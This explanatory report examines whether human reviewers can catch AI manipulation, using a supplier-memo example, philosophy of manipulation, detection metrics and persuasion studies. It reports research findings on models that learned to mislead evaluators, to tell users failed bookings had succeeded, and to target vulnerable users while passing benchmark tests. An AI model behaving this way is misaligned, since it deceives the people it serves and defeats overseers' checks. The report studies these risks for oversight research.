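# Whether human reviewers can catch AI manipulation in emails, articles and decisions

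## Persuasion, manipulation and what a reviewer can check

AI systems now draft emails, news articles and business recommendations, and organisations often ask a human reviewer to check these drafts before they are sent, published or acted on. Researchers disagree about whether reviewers can notice when a text steers its reader, partly because the word "manipulation" covers several kinds of influence, not all of them visible in the text.

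Suppose a company has to choose between two packaging suppliers, Alder and Birch, and a manager asks the company's AI assistant to read both bids and recommend one. The assistant writes a memo recommending Alder for three reasons: its unit price is 6% lower, it delivered every order on time last quarter, and its warehouse is only twenty kilometres away. All three are true, but the memo leaves out two other facts in the files. Alder delivered one order in five late over the year before that quarter, and Birch would cost less in total because its price includes freight, which Alder bills separately. The manager reads the memo, finds the reasons sensible and approves Alder.

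Every sentence in that memo would pass a fact-check, but the manager made a choice she probably would not have made if she had seen the whole file. Whether the memo persuaded or manipulated her depends on how one defines the two terms.

### Persuasion in a broad and a narrow sense

"Persuasion" has two meanings in this literature that are easy to confuse. In the narrow sense, persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, while manipulation skips that step by deceiving them. Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, draws this distinction in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026). In the broad sense, persuasion is nearly any way of changing a mind. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses a definition between these two. It excludes force and threats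 that nobody could resist, but includes rational argument, manipulation and the many messages that mix them.

This report uses "persuasion" broadly, to mean changing someone's beliefs or actions through any communication, including good reasons. The broad sense fits the experimental evidence better because experiments that record a change of mind do not usually show how it came about. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning, for instance through deception, pressure or selective presentation. Covert influence is influence whose aim or existence the affected person does not know about. Some philosophers think manipulation and covert influence are the same thing.

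### Must manipulation be hidden?

The best-known defence of that view is Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's *Online Manipulation* (2019), which defines manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decision-making. It compares two cases. In the first, friends who know that you love martinis but shouldn't drink put the finest martinis in front of you. In the second, friends who know that you worry about your weight share articles about the calories in alcohol where you are likely to see them, without telling you why, and you decide to stay sober. The articles are accurate and you would endorse the decision, but Susser and colleagues hold that only the friends who shared the articles manipulated you. You could see the martinis for what they were and brace yourself, whereas the articles led you to act for someone else's reasons while you thought the decision was entirely your own.

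The supplier memo resembles the calorie articles more than the martinis, though not perfectly. The manager knows the memo is supposed to influence her, because she asked for it, but she does not know how the assistant chose the facts. Susser and colleagues allow for this by counting an influence as hidden when it undermines an assumption that people can usually rely on. Their example is the graphic warning on a cigarette packet. Smokers can guess roughly why it is there, so it is not manipulative. But if the alcohol lobby had paid officials to print it to push smokers toward drink, the guess would be wrong and the influence would be hidden. The manager assumes that the three reasons in the memo are the three that matter most.

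Open pressure is an obvious problem for this account. In his survey *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026), Robert Noggle points to nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides neither the method nor the aim, yet most people would still call the nagging manipulative. In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum answer that an open influence you cannot resist is coercion, and that if you could have resisted but didn't, you acted on bad reasons. In a shorter article from the same year, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, they add that they suspect such cases are mostly failed attempts at concealment.

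That reply keeps the definition tidy but makes it somewhat less useful. Suppose a pensioner gets an email saying that her whole family will be ashamed of her if she does not sign by noon. The email hides very little, but a person screening her mail would want to stop it whether or not it met a philosopher's definition of manipulation.

The main alternative defines manipulation by what the influence does to the target's thinking. Noggle proposed in a 1996 paper that there are ideals for beliefs, desires and emotions, and that a manipulator tries to make them fall short. Under these ideals, a belief should be true, an emotion should fit the situation, and attention should go to whatever matters most to the choice. The ideal for attention closely fits the supplier case. The manager has no false beliefs about the individual facts in the memo, but she is focusing on a warehouse twenty kilometres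 away when she should be focusing on the freight bill. Concealment may help to misdirect her attention, but on Noggle's account it is not what makes the influence manipulative.

Accounts that treat manipulation as a kind of trickery have their own difficulty with nagging, since a nagged parent need not believe or feel anything mistaken. Some philosophers therefore define manipulation as trickery *or* pressure, which covers the cases without explaining what they have in common. Noggle has more recently proposed that both induce a mistake, and that pressure does so by getting people to act against their better judgement. Others have given up on a strict definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Shlomo Cohen treats manipulation as a cluster of features with no sharp boundary. It also reports Anne Barnhill's argument that, for many practical purposes, agreeing on a definition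 matters less than naming the feature that prompted the complaint and asking whether influence of that sort is a problem. Barnhill's advice seems right for reviewers, because a colleague can check and correct a specific complaint such as "the memo leaves out freight", whereas calling the memo manipulative starts an argument.

One remaining complication for AI is that every memo leaves something out. Defenders of "nudges" (small changes in how a choice is presented, meant to improve the decision) make a similar point about doctors, who must mention either the survival rate or the death rate first and so cannot avoid framing the choice. Noggle responds with the example of a man on a crowded underground train who uses the unavoidable jostling to bump a rival for a job out of the door. The fact that some bumping was unavoidable does not excuse the bump he chose. The example is more useful for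 judging whether an omission is wrong than for detecting manipulation, because a slanted memo and an honestly brief one can contain exactly the same sentences.

The other complication is intent, because Susser and colleagues require that somebody means the influence to be hidden. An AI assistant might favour Alder because an employee told it to, because Alder planted an instruction in its bid, or because the assistant read Alder's brochure first and gave it too much weight. Philosophers have proposed dropping the requirement of intent, saying that machines manipulate only in a looser sense, blaming designers who took too little care, or counting an influence as manipulative when it operates regardless of whether it shows people good reasons. None of these approaches lets a reviewer tell from the memo whether anyone intended the influence, because the memo would look the same in all three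 cases.

### A definition that fits machine-written text

El-Sayed and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, avoid the problem by defining the output and leaving the system's state of mind alone. A piece of AI text is manipulative, on their definition, if it meets these conditions together:

- someone generates and communicates it in a manner likely to shape, reinforce or change what people believe, prefer or do;
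- it works by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information;
- it does so in ways likely to damage the independence or quality of the person's decision-making.

Rationally persuasive text also meets the opening condition, but it works through relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. The supplier memo is hard to classify because it does offer relevant facts, but it counts as manipulative because it cherry-picks them. El-Sayed and colleagues list cherry-picking among the ways of altering the environment in which someone chooses, along with anchoring (giving an opening figure that pulls later estimates toward it) and decoys (options included only to make another look good). They rate this family of techniques as an intermediate risk, below deception and emotional tactics such as fearmongering, partly because every conversation involves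 structuring information in some way. They also concede that rational and manipulative persuasion are hard to separate in practice, as when a fitness coach cites sound evidence on the benefits of exercise and shames the client's body in the same session.

Their account separates harm in the process from harm in the outcome. Alder might have an excellent year and deliver everything on time, and the memo would still have damaged the manager's ability to decide for herself. An honest memo can also lead to a bad purchase if nobody knew the decisive fact. It follows that a company cannot tell from how the contract turned out whether its reviewer missed something. (Legislators tend to care more about outcomes; the EU's AI Act asks about significant harm.)

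Manipulative cues in a text are also an unreliable guide to its effect on readers. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, reports nine studies with 10,101 participants. The researchers counted manipulative cues in the model's messages and measured how far participants' beliefs and behaviour moved compared with those of people who only read information cards. In one condition, similar to the supplier memo, they gave the model a hidden goal but told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. How often the model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how well it succeeded, so a reviewer who counts suspicious phrases may pass a text that still sways people.

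In *Online Manipulation*, Susser and colleagues call manipulation a "success concept", meaning that it has happened only if the attempt worked. A reviewer who reads a draft before it goes out can therefore find at most an attempt. The wording of El-Sayed and colleagues suits this kind of review better because it includes "likely to", so it can apply before anyone has acted on the text.

### Authorship, falsehood and steering

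People who promise to catch AI manipulation may have any of three different tasks in mind: checking whether an AI wrote the text, whether a claim in it is false, or whether the text steers its reader.

In the supplier case, the manager asked an AI for the memo, so even a perfect detector of machine-written prose would give her no new information. It would also flag an even-handed memo from the same assistant, and it would miss a slanted one that a purchasing officer had typed by hand. Knowing who wrote a memo can make a reader more careful, but it doesn't show her that the freight bill is missing.

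Checking for falsehood works better. It covers fact-checkable claims, which are statements that someone could test against evidence, and it catches lies, which are a large part of manipulation. Here the manager could check the price, the delivery record and the distance against the files, and she would find all three accurate. The text arguably implies a false claim, that Alder is the better choice, but no single sentence states it. To test that claim, she would have to redo the comparison between the bids, which is the work she gave to the assistant.

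Steering is the hardest to check because the evidence for it often lies outside the text. A reviewer can look for flattery, invented urgency and appeals to guilt in the wording, but an omission leaves no trace there, so she has to compare the memo with what the assistant could have written. If she has both bids, the older delivery records and some view of her own about what matters in a supplier, she might spot the problem in ten minutes. Even a very sharp reader couldn't detect the omission without these, and training her to read more suspiciously would mostly make her suspicious of honest memos too.

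### Who reviews an email, an article or a decision

The information a reviewer has varies a good deal with the setting. An email usually has one human reviewer, its recipient, though a software filter may screen it first. She has a few seconds to judge the message, using its contents and whatever she knows about the sender. Manipulation is harder to catch in a long exchange. El-Sayed and colleagues warn that prolonged interaction allows influence in small, sometimes unnoticeable increments, so individual messages need not look odd.

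An article's editor can ask the writer for sources, call in a fact-checker and hold publication for a day. She also has a little distance from the article because she is checking it on behalf of the readers it might sway. But an article slanted skilfully enough to sway those readers may sway her too.

When an AI recommends a decision, the reviewer is the manager, doctor or official who must approve it before it takes effect. She typically has more power than the recipient of an email, because she can demand the underlying files, ask for the case against the recommendation, or send the work back. But she is also the person the AI would be manipulating. If the manipulation works, her review has failed, though she will probably feel that she reviewed the recommendation properly.

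### Measuring how well a reviewer does

A few terms from the study of detection can be used to compare reviewers, human or automated. Suppose ten supplier memos arrive in a month and two are slanted. The base rate, the share of items that are manipulative, is 20%. A detector scores each memo from 0 to 100 for how slanted it seems. The slanted memos score 90 and 60. Two harmless ones score 70 and 65, and the other six score below 55.

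If the company flags every memo above 80, it catches one of the two slanted memos and flags none of the harmless ones. The hit rate, the share of manipulative items flagged, is 50%, and the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless items flagged, is zero. If it flags every memo above 55, it catches both slanted memos, for a hit rate of 100%, but it also flags two of the eight harmless ones, for a false-alarm rate of 25%. Half of the flags are now mistakes. Either rate can be misleading without the other, since a reviewer who flags every memo has a perfect hit rate. The rarer slanted memos are, the larger the share of flags that fall on harmless ones, which is a serious problem for software that filters all of a company's mail.

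Researchers often use AUROC (short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve") because it does not depend on the threshold for flagging an item. It is the chance that the detector gives a random manipulative item a higher score than a random harmless one. Two slanted and eight harmless memos make sixteen such pairs. The slanted memo at 90 scores higher than all eight harmless ones, and the slanted memo at 60 scores higher than six but lower than those at 70 and 65. The detector therefore ranks 14 of the 16 pairs correctly, an AUROC of 87.5%. Guessing would give 50%, and a perfect detector would give 100%.

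All of these figures can be calculated only if someone knows which two memos were slanted. Researchers in a laboratory know because they told the model to slant them, but in an office nobody knows until someone opens the files. The labels also depend on the definition of manipulation, which philosophers dispute. The email that openly shames a pensioner into signing is manipulative if the test is how it affects her reasoning, but not if manipulation must be hidden. Two studies could therefore give the same reviewers the same emails and report different hit rates.

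## The view that AI persuasion will outrun human review

Some researchers expect human review to fail because AI systems will get better at convincing people faster than people get better at resisting them. Before ChatGPT was released, Kokotajlo's *Persuasion Tools* (2020) discussed a scenario by Wei Dai, another writer on AI risk, in which a program accepts any conclusion and any audience and returns the arguments most likely to convince that audience. Many persuasion techniques work only after long refinement on a particular kind of target. Kokotajlo argued that human persuaders rarely have the data or the time for this, but that an AI system with access to millions of conversations would have both.

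He was mainly concerned about ideologies that spread faster and are harder for followers to leave, but he was less worried than the scenario suggests. He expected gradual progress, improving defences and a shift in the balance that "isn't huge". He gave a 5% chance that the problem would prove more important than AI alignment, the task of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend.

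Barnes (2021), in *Risks from AI persuasion*, explained why AI might improve faster at persuasion than at honesty. An attempt to persuade someone takes minutes, and a developer can find out whether it worked by asking the person. Barnes estimated that $100 million would buy 30 million ten-minute conversations with paid participants who report their opinions afterwards. Checking whether an explanation is correct requires an expert, who is slower and costs more. A company that trains its assistant on customer ratings may therefore end up with one that tells people what they want to hear, even though nobody there intended this.

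Barnes counted an AI as capable of "highly competent persuasion" if about half of the people who talked to it for as long as they liked came to trust it more than their other sources of information, even after being warned that it might lie and fake evidence. She gave a 15% chance that developers could build such a system at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods. For a companion or an assistant with less influence over its user, she said 30%. She called these numbers "very made-up" and guessed that the threat was perhaps ten times smaller than that from the standard scenarios of misaligned AI.

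The heads of AI companies have been less guarded. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in October 2023 that he expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". In October 2026 Elon Musk predicted that super-persuasive superintelligences would "one-shot" many people (win them over in a single attempt), possibly including him. Tadepalli (2026) quotes both posts in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* but argues that the worry has not come true so far. Neither post gives a reason, so they are little more than evidence of what industry leaders fear.

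Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI systems with the wrong objectives could sway important decisions, including the judgements of the people who audit them. Their experiments used ordinary survey participants as the audience, so they did not test whether AI can sway auditors. An undated forum post, *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, makes a similar point about the leaders of AI companies, whom it describes as the most obvious early targets. These leaders are also reviewers, because they can decide whether a system is released.

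### The argument in five premises

None of these writers sets out a full case against human review, but their points combine into one:

1. AI systems keep getting better at persuasion.
2. People do not get better at resisting persuasion, or do so more slowly.
3. The reviewer reads the same text as the person it targets, so it can influence her in the same way.
4. Developers train models on human approval, which rewards whatever passes a human check, whether or not it is true.
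5. AI systems write so much that a reviewer has little time for each item.

The claim that AI manipulation will get past human reviewers has a weak version and a strong one. The weak version is that reviewers will miss many subtle cases, and the strong version is that no form of human review will work. A company that believes the weak version should add checks and expect some failures, while one that believes the strong version should stop counting human approval as protection. People cite the same experiments for both versions, but the experiments support one much more than the other.

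### Rising skill and poor resistance

There is good evidence that AI systems are becoming more persuasive, at least in text conversations. Tadepalli describes a 2025 meta-analysis of seven studies that found AI systems about as persuasive as humans on average, though results varied widely between studies. By 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues found that frontier models were more persuasive than championship debaters and professional canvassers.

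However, the models in those contests argued openly for a position, while the supplier memo looks like neutral advice. A system could get much better at open argument without getting much better at hidden persuasion, although a model that can identify which facts persuade people can presumably also identify which ones to leave out.

There is less evidence about resistance to manipulation. Barnes herself raised the objection that our ancestors gained by manipulating others and by not falling for manipulation, so evolution should have left people with few easy weaknesses to exploit. Kokotajlo granted that people had become harder to fool with older forms of propaganda. But he thought the new tools would learn faster than their targets, because the tools get constant feedback from the whole population, whereas earlier propagandists relied on slow, noisy signals.

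The best recent measurement supports this view. Hackenburg and colleagues checked the claims made in their study's conversations and compared the share that were inaccurate with how strongly participants felt that their partner had "lied or made things up". The correlation was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Participants who heard less accurate claims were also as likely to feel they had learned a lot as those who heard more accurate ones.

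Those participants were chatting with a stranger, though, and nobody had asked them to verify anything. An editor with a search engine and time to check claims is better placed to catch manipulation. One measurement also can't establish a trend, so it remains an assumption that people's resistance will stay flat while AI's persuasive skill rises. The weaker conclusion, that reviewers will miss a lot, doesn't depend on that assumption, because poor resistance today is enough to support it.

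### What training on approval did to evaluators

The claim about training has the most direct experimental support. Developers commonly train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer trains the first model to score well on those predictions. If raters sometimes approve wrong answers that sound right, this training rewards the model for sounding right even when it is wrong.

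Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training can teach a model to mislead human evaluators when nobody intends it. They used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could write tests and run it. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts. They did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

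For the reading task, the researchers trained one model on ratings of similar arguments and another on the general preferences of chatbot users. For programming, they used an automatic check in place of a quick human one. Its verdicts correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation among human verdicts.

| Task and source of approval | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after training | Share of all verdicts that were mistaken, before and after training |
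|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general user preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, stand-in for a quick check | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Training made the models' answers more popular but barely more correct. If wrong answers stand in for manipulative ones, the share that evaluators caught in the top row fell from 59% to about 35%. Greater leniency alone does not explain this, because evaluators who approved more of everything would also have accepted more right answers, and their overall error rate need not have risen. In the top row it rose to 58.5%, above the 50% expected from random guessing.

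The evaluators were still trying. In the reading task, they used their full three minutes both before and after the model's training. In the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. After the training, they also judged more of the wrong arguments in the reading task to be "correct" with 100% confidence.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness instead of approval. Those models gave more right answers, and when they were wrong they misled evaluators far less often. This comparison is the strongest part of the study because it suggests that training for approval, rather than training in general, made the models more misleading.

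Models deliberately trained to produce flawed work turned out to be a poor test of detection methods. One method, which uses a model's internal activity, had reached an AUROC of 99.3% on a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code. When Wen and colleagues tried a similar method on their own model, which was trained to win human approval, it did little better than guessing.

These results cover only wrong answers, which are one part of manipulation, though some of the arguments that evaluators accepted rested on invented or selectively quoted evidence and would count as manipulation under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition. The models were small even for 2024, with about seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Current systems make fewer mistakes on tasks like these, but the remaining mistakes may be harder to see, so the percentages can't be assumed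 to hold for them.

### When the harm falls on a few

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied approval from users rather than from paid raters. They trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback in four settings: therapy-like conversations, help with bookings, advice about risky choices and political questions. Other language models played all the users.

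When every simulated user gave feedback that a model could exploit, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In the booking setting, the model learned to tell users that a failed booking had succeeded. The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by letting only 2% of users reward harmful answers. The model learned to identify these users and gave them harmful encouragement, while behaving properly with the other 98%.

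Published tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) often showed little change after training. In the 2% case, they showed no difference from the original model. Such tests average over many ordinary prompts, and the model behaved fine with ordinary users.

Williams and colleagues tested two safeguards, with mixed results. First, they added safety examples, which made up as much as three-quarters of the training data. Harmful behaviour in the therapy setting hardly fell, but scores on the public tests improved, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have thought the problem was shrinking. They also used another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the trained model stopped lying about bookings and began nudging users away from making one, which is harder to object to. The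 reviewing model could recognise the blatant behaviour in the therapy and political settings, but it often missed the subtler behaviour in the other two settings.

The simulated users are a serious limitation. The researchers wrote the rules by which these users rewarded bad answers, and they concede that the advice setting was unrealistic. The study therefore shows what training can do if such users exist, but not how many there are. Williams and colleagues add that paid raters are harder to target than users because a model usually knows nothing about the rater who will score it. A company's assistant, however, may have access to years of a manager's emails.

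In their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used far more capable models but instructed them to persuade. The results raise the estimate of how persuasive models can be, but the experiments did not test whether training on approval leads models to persuade without being instructed to.

### Reading the same text, in too little time

When the reviewer is also the target, the text can discourage them from checking. In the supplier case, the memo that makes Alder look like the obvious choice also makes further checking look like a waste of the manager's time.

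The 2% result complicates this. A reviewer who pulled up one of the harmful therapy conversations would not have been under its influence, and Williams and colleagues think any outside judge would have seen what was wrong with the kind of answer their model gave. But she would have had trouble finding one. Suppose 2% of conversations go wrong and she reads 50 at random. The chance that she sees no bad ones is 0.98^50, or about 36%. She would have to read 149 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Human review fails here because the reviewer isn't reading what the target reads, and better sampling would help her more than better judgment.

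A more ordinary problem is that review takes time. In Hackenburg and colleagues' contests, the elite debaters took around 95 seconds to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI systems produced 294 words in under a second. A reviewer who reads 250 words a minute needs about 70 seconds to read the AI's reply, before checking any of it.

The same arithmetic casts doubt on how far the reading experiment generalises. The passages that Wen and colleagues used averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), or roughly 3,750 English words. Reading that much takes fifteen minutes at 250 words a minute, but the evaluators had only three, so they couldn't read most of the evidence and had to rely on the model's argument. Their situation resembles that of someone clearing an inbox. It is much less like that of a board choosing a supplier for the next five years, because a company that reviews one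 such memo a month can spend an afternoon on it.

### What the conclusion depends on

Reviewers could still miss manipulation even if several of these premises were false. If developers stopped training models on human approval, a fraudster could still ask a model for a misleading email. If models stopped getting more persuasive, evaluators like those in the reading experiment would still accept about two-thirds of the trained models' wrong answers. A reviewer with plenty of time could still approve the supplier memo if she had only the memo to go on.

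The conclusion holds only if the reviewer relies on the text she is reviewing. Once she opens both bids, persuasive writing cannot change the freight charge in Alder's. The weak version assumes that reviewers often rely on the text this way, which is probably true in busy offices, while the strong version assumes that they would do so under every possible way of organising a review.

The experiment by Wen and colleagues contains a counterexample to this view. The researchers knew which answers to the reading questions were wrong because groups of three to five people had already answered the same questions without a time limit. Those people worked from the passage and never saw the model's argument. So for these questions, the model's persuasiveness could not affect the human review, although the review took several people's time for each answer.

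A defender of the strong version can reply that the reviewer has to decide to open the bids, and a convincing memo gives her no reason to. This is a good objection to leaving the check to her judgement, but it is much weaker if the company requires someone who has not seen the memo to compare the bids before anyone signs.

Review is harder when people cannot redo the work. An AI system might recommend a supplier after analysing ten years of shipping data that no employee could get through, or propose a drug for reasons that only a handful of specialists can follow. The reviewer may then have only the system's own account to rely on, and the strong version of this view becomes plausible. Neither Wen and colleagues nor Williams and colleagues tested work of that kind. The reading and programming experiment could not have tested it in the same way, because it needed questions whose answers people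 had already established.

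## The view that persuasive skill will not become large unnoticed influence

Sceptics accept most of the experimental evidence that AI systems can persuade people, but they doubt that this skill will change many minds outside experiments, where nobody pays people to talk to a chatbot. Their argument is mainly about politics and the general public, so it applies only indirectly to reviewers, whose job is to read what the AI wrote.

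Simon argues that persuasiveness is the "easy" part, that getting someone's attention is harder, and that shifting a view the person already holds is harder still. Ben Tappin of the London School of Economics also considers attention the larger obstacle, although he helped run the contests in which Hackenburg and colleagues found AI more persuasive than champion debaters. Tadepalli reasons that if every political campaign and intelligence agency can use a superhuman persuader, its effects should be visible by now, and he finds no evidence of them.

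### Attention is scarcer than persuasive skill

A message's total effect on the public is roughly the number of people who see it multiplied by its average effect on each person. The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that audience size varies far more than the effect per person. Widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but very persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones.

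Suppose a video ad shifts its viewers' opinions by 1 point on a 0–100 scale and a million people watch it. A chatbot shifts its users' opinions by 10 points, but only 20,000 people agree to talk to it. The ad's total effect is five times as large, at 1,000,000 points compared with 200,000.

Tappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, thinks real campaigns face a trade-off of this kind. Most studies of political chatbots use conversations of five to ten minutes. People are busy and most are not very interested in politics, so the number willing to have such a conversation may be a fraction of those who would watch a 30-second ad. Results from the 2026 US midterm elections are consistent with this. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that one firm's 3 million AI campaign texts led to about 35,000 conversations, or roughly 12 for every 1,000 messages.

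The cost of reaching people also limits how much a campaign gains from a better persuader. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, with this cost included, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. Saving a quarter to a half would be useful, but it would not transform an election.

The argument is weaker for a company whose chatbot people already consult. A campaign has to buy attention, but the developer of a popular assistant already has it, as does anyone who can tamper with the assistant. Estimates of how many US adults have used AI for election information range from 8% to 40%, depending on the wording of the survey question. Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية* ("American study") reports that in a Yale study of about 2,500 people who used chatbots at least weekly, 36% asked for help choosing a Senate candidate.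 Once users had shared their political views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79% of conversations and Claude in 40%.

So far, researchers have measured only a small political slant in ordinary users' accounts. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (CITP Blog, Princeton University, 2026) describes an audit in which 160 ChatGPT users in five states asked the same election questions in their own accounts, with the memory feature on and off, just before the midterms. Two AI judges rated each answer from −3 (favours Democrats) to +3 (favours Republicans). Turning memory on changed the slant by roughly 0.1 points beyond the answers' normal variation, and the change tended to favour the user's own party.

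These preliminary figures describe the answers, not their effect on voters. But the slant came mainly from what the answers emphasised, as in the supplier memo. ChatGPT openly recommended a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote, so a reviewer looking for open endorsements would have missed nearly all of the slant.

### Settled opinions and the freedom to leave

People who already have a firm opinion are harder to move. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports on experiments around national elections in three countries. A chatbot moved Trump supporters almost 4 points toward Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, while chatbots in Canada and Poland moved opposition supporters by up to 10 points. About 1 in 25 Americans changed their stated voting intention, compared with roughly 1 in 10 Canadians and Poles. A plausible reason is that Americans had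 firmer opinions about their two candidates, though the countries differ in many other ways.

David Rand, a senior author of the research, cautioned that voting intentions are not votes. The sceptical case can't rest on that distinction alone, however, because *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also reports sizeable effects on political behaviour.

Outside experiments, people can also close the window when a chatbot starts lecturing them. This protects them well against open persuasion but poorly against covert influence, because people who don't know a chatbot is steering them have no particular reason to leave.

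### Looking for effects in the midterms

The 2026 midterms seem to fit Tadepalli's account. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reports that sponsors spent over $187 million promoting nearly 300 AI-generated ads, up from about $50,000 in 2024. Republicans sponsored most of them, but the Democrats won in a landslide. In Texas, James Talarico beat Ken Paxton, whose campaign had released an AI-generated video of Talarico defacing a Bible.

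Covert foreign campaigns did no better at finding an audience. Graphika, a social network analysis firm, studied three China-linked groups of accounts on X and found that most of the attention they drew came from within their own circles. A Russian operation used more than 50 fake accounts, 150,000 posts and 1,000 automated accounts to target elections in several countries, but this is not evidence that real voters read the posts.

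The ads are weak evidence about AI persuasion, though. Many of them used AI to alter real footage or to show scenes too absurd to believe, which has little to do with how well a model argues in conversation. The Republicans' defeat also doesn't prove that the ads had no effect, because the party might have lost by more without them.

A more general problem with Tadepalli's argument is that the most successful covert influence is the least likely to be discovered. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told CNA that some attempts to sway the midterms may have gone unnoticed until much later. The fact that the polls predicted the result doesn't support the argument either, because pollsters would have counted any persuaded voters along with everyone else.

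One possible counterexample comes from 2025, when researchers ran AI bots on Reddit without authorisation and claimed that the bots were substantially better than humans at changing people's opinions. According to the asimovaddendum newsletter's *Weekly Roundup (30 April, 2025)*, the university then said it would not publish the findings, which makes them difficult to verify.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

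A randomised experiment avoids the problem of undiscovered influence because the researchers know who received it. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) describes the most relevant one. Kalla had also contributed to the evidence that worries people about AI persuasion. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that leading models outperformed standard campaign ads in survey experiments with 19,145 people.

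The field experiment lasted eight weeks, and the researchers registered their plan in advance. They randomly assigned 3,160 participants to one of three groups:

- The covert group used a custom-built chatbot. Whenever a certain economic policy came up naturally, it argued against the participant's earlier view without saying that it was trying to persuade them.
- The comparison group used an unmodified chatbot.
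- The open group used an unmodified chatbot and then had one conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a policy question with two possible answers, these effects equal 1 and 21 percentage points.

A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. Suppose answers on a 0–100 scale follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 25, so that about two-thirds of people answer between 25 and 75. The covert effect would then be a shift of 0.85 points and the open effect a shift of 9 points. A person who started at the average would move past about 1% of the population after the covert treatment and 14% after the open conversation.

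The true covert effect could be zero or several times larger than the estimate. A rough calculation, assuming three groups of equal size and no adjustment for earlier views, gives a 95% margin of error of about 0.085 standard deviations either way. This is not the study's own interval, and adjusting for earlier views would narrow it. Even the top of the range, about 0.12, is only a third of the open effect.

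The open conversation may have had an advantage because it came last. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of a conversation's immediate effect remained after a month. If the open effect faded as much, it would fall to about 0.13 to 0.15, which is still about four times the covert effect.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because chatbots cannot force users into an openly persuasive conversation. That seems right for political attitudes, but the implications for reviewers depend on why the covert effect was so small.

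One explanation is that the chatbot rarely had a chance to argue. If the policy came up for only one participant in ten, an average effect of 0.034 could reflect an effect of 0.34 among those participants, which is almost as large as the effect of the open conversation. Another explanation is that covert argument is weak even when the topic comes up often, perhaps because a chatbot that hides its aim cannot argue forcefully. Rare opportunities to argue would protect the public, but the manager in the supplier case would not have that protection, because her assistant writes about suppliers every time she asks it to.

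A study in which the topic was always present gives some support to the first explanation. UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known* reports that about 2,500 people consulted a biased AI while writing about issues such as the death penalty, and that their views moved toward the AI's position. Telling them about the bias, before or afterwards, did not reduce the effect. The study differs from Kalla's in too many ways to settle the matter, but it shows that an assistant can shift people's political attitudes while they are using it for something else.

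The small average effect also doesn't show whether participants noticed the slant. They may have spotted it and discounted it, or missed it because it was too faint to move them. The experiment is therefore good evidence against large covert effects on political attitudes, but it doesn't show that anyone could have detected the chatbot's slant.

### Choices without a settled opinion

Kalla's chatbot argued against a view each participant already held. The manager probably had no opinion about Alder or Birch before she opened the memo, so the assistant did not have to change her mind.

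People can also change their behavior without changing their beliefs much. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) ran an experiment with about 4,000 Americans, some of whom talked to an AI assistant for up to five minutes about inflation and their finances. These participants mostly asked about household budgets, and the AI generally recommended spending less.

The advice changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending. Their uncertainty, explanations of inflation and understanding of economic concepts stayed largely the same. A researcher who measured only those three things would have concluded that the conversation did very little. Nobody designed the advice to manipulate, so the experiment shows only that choices can be easier to change than the beliefs behind them.

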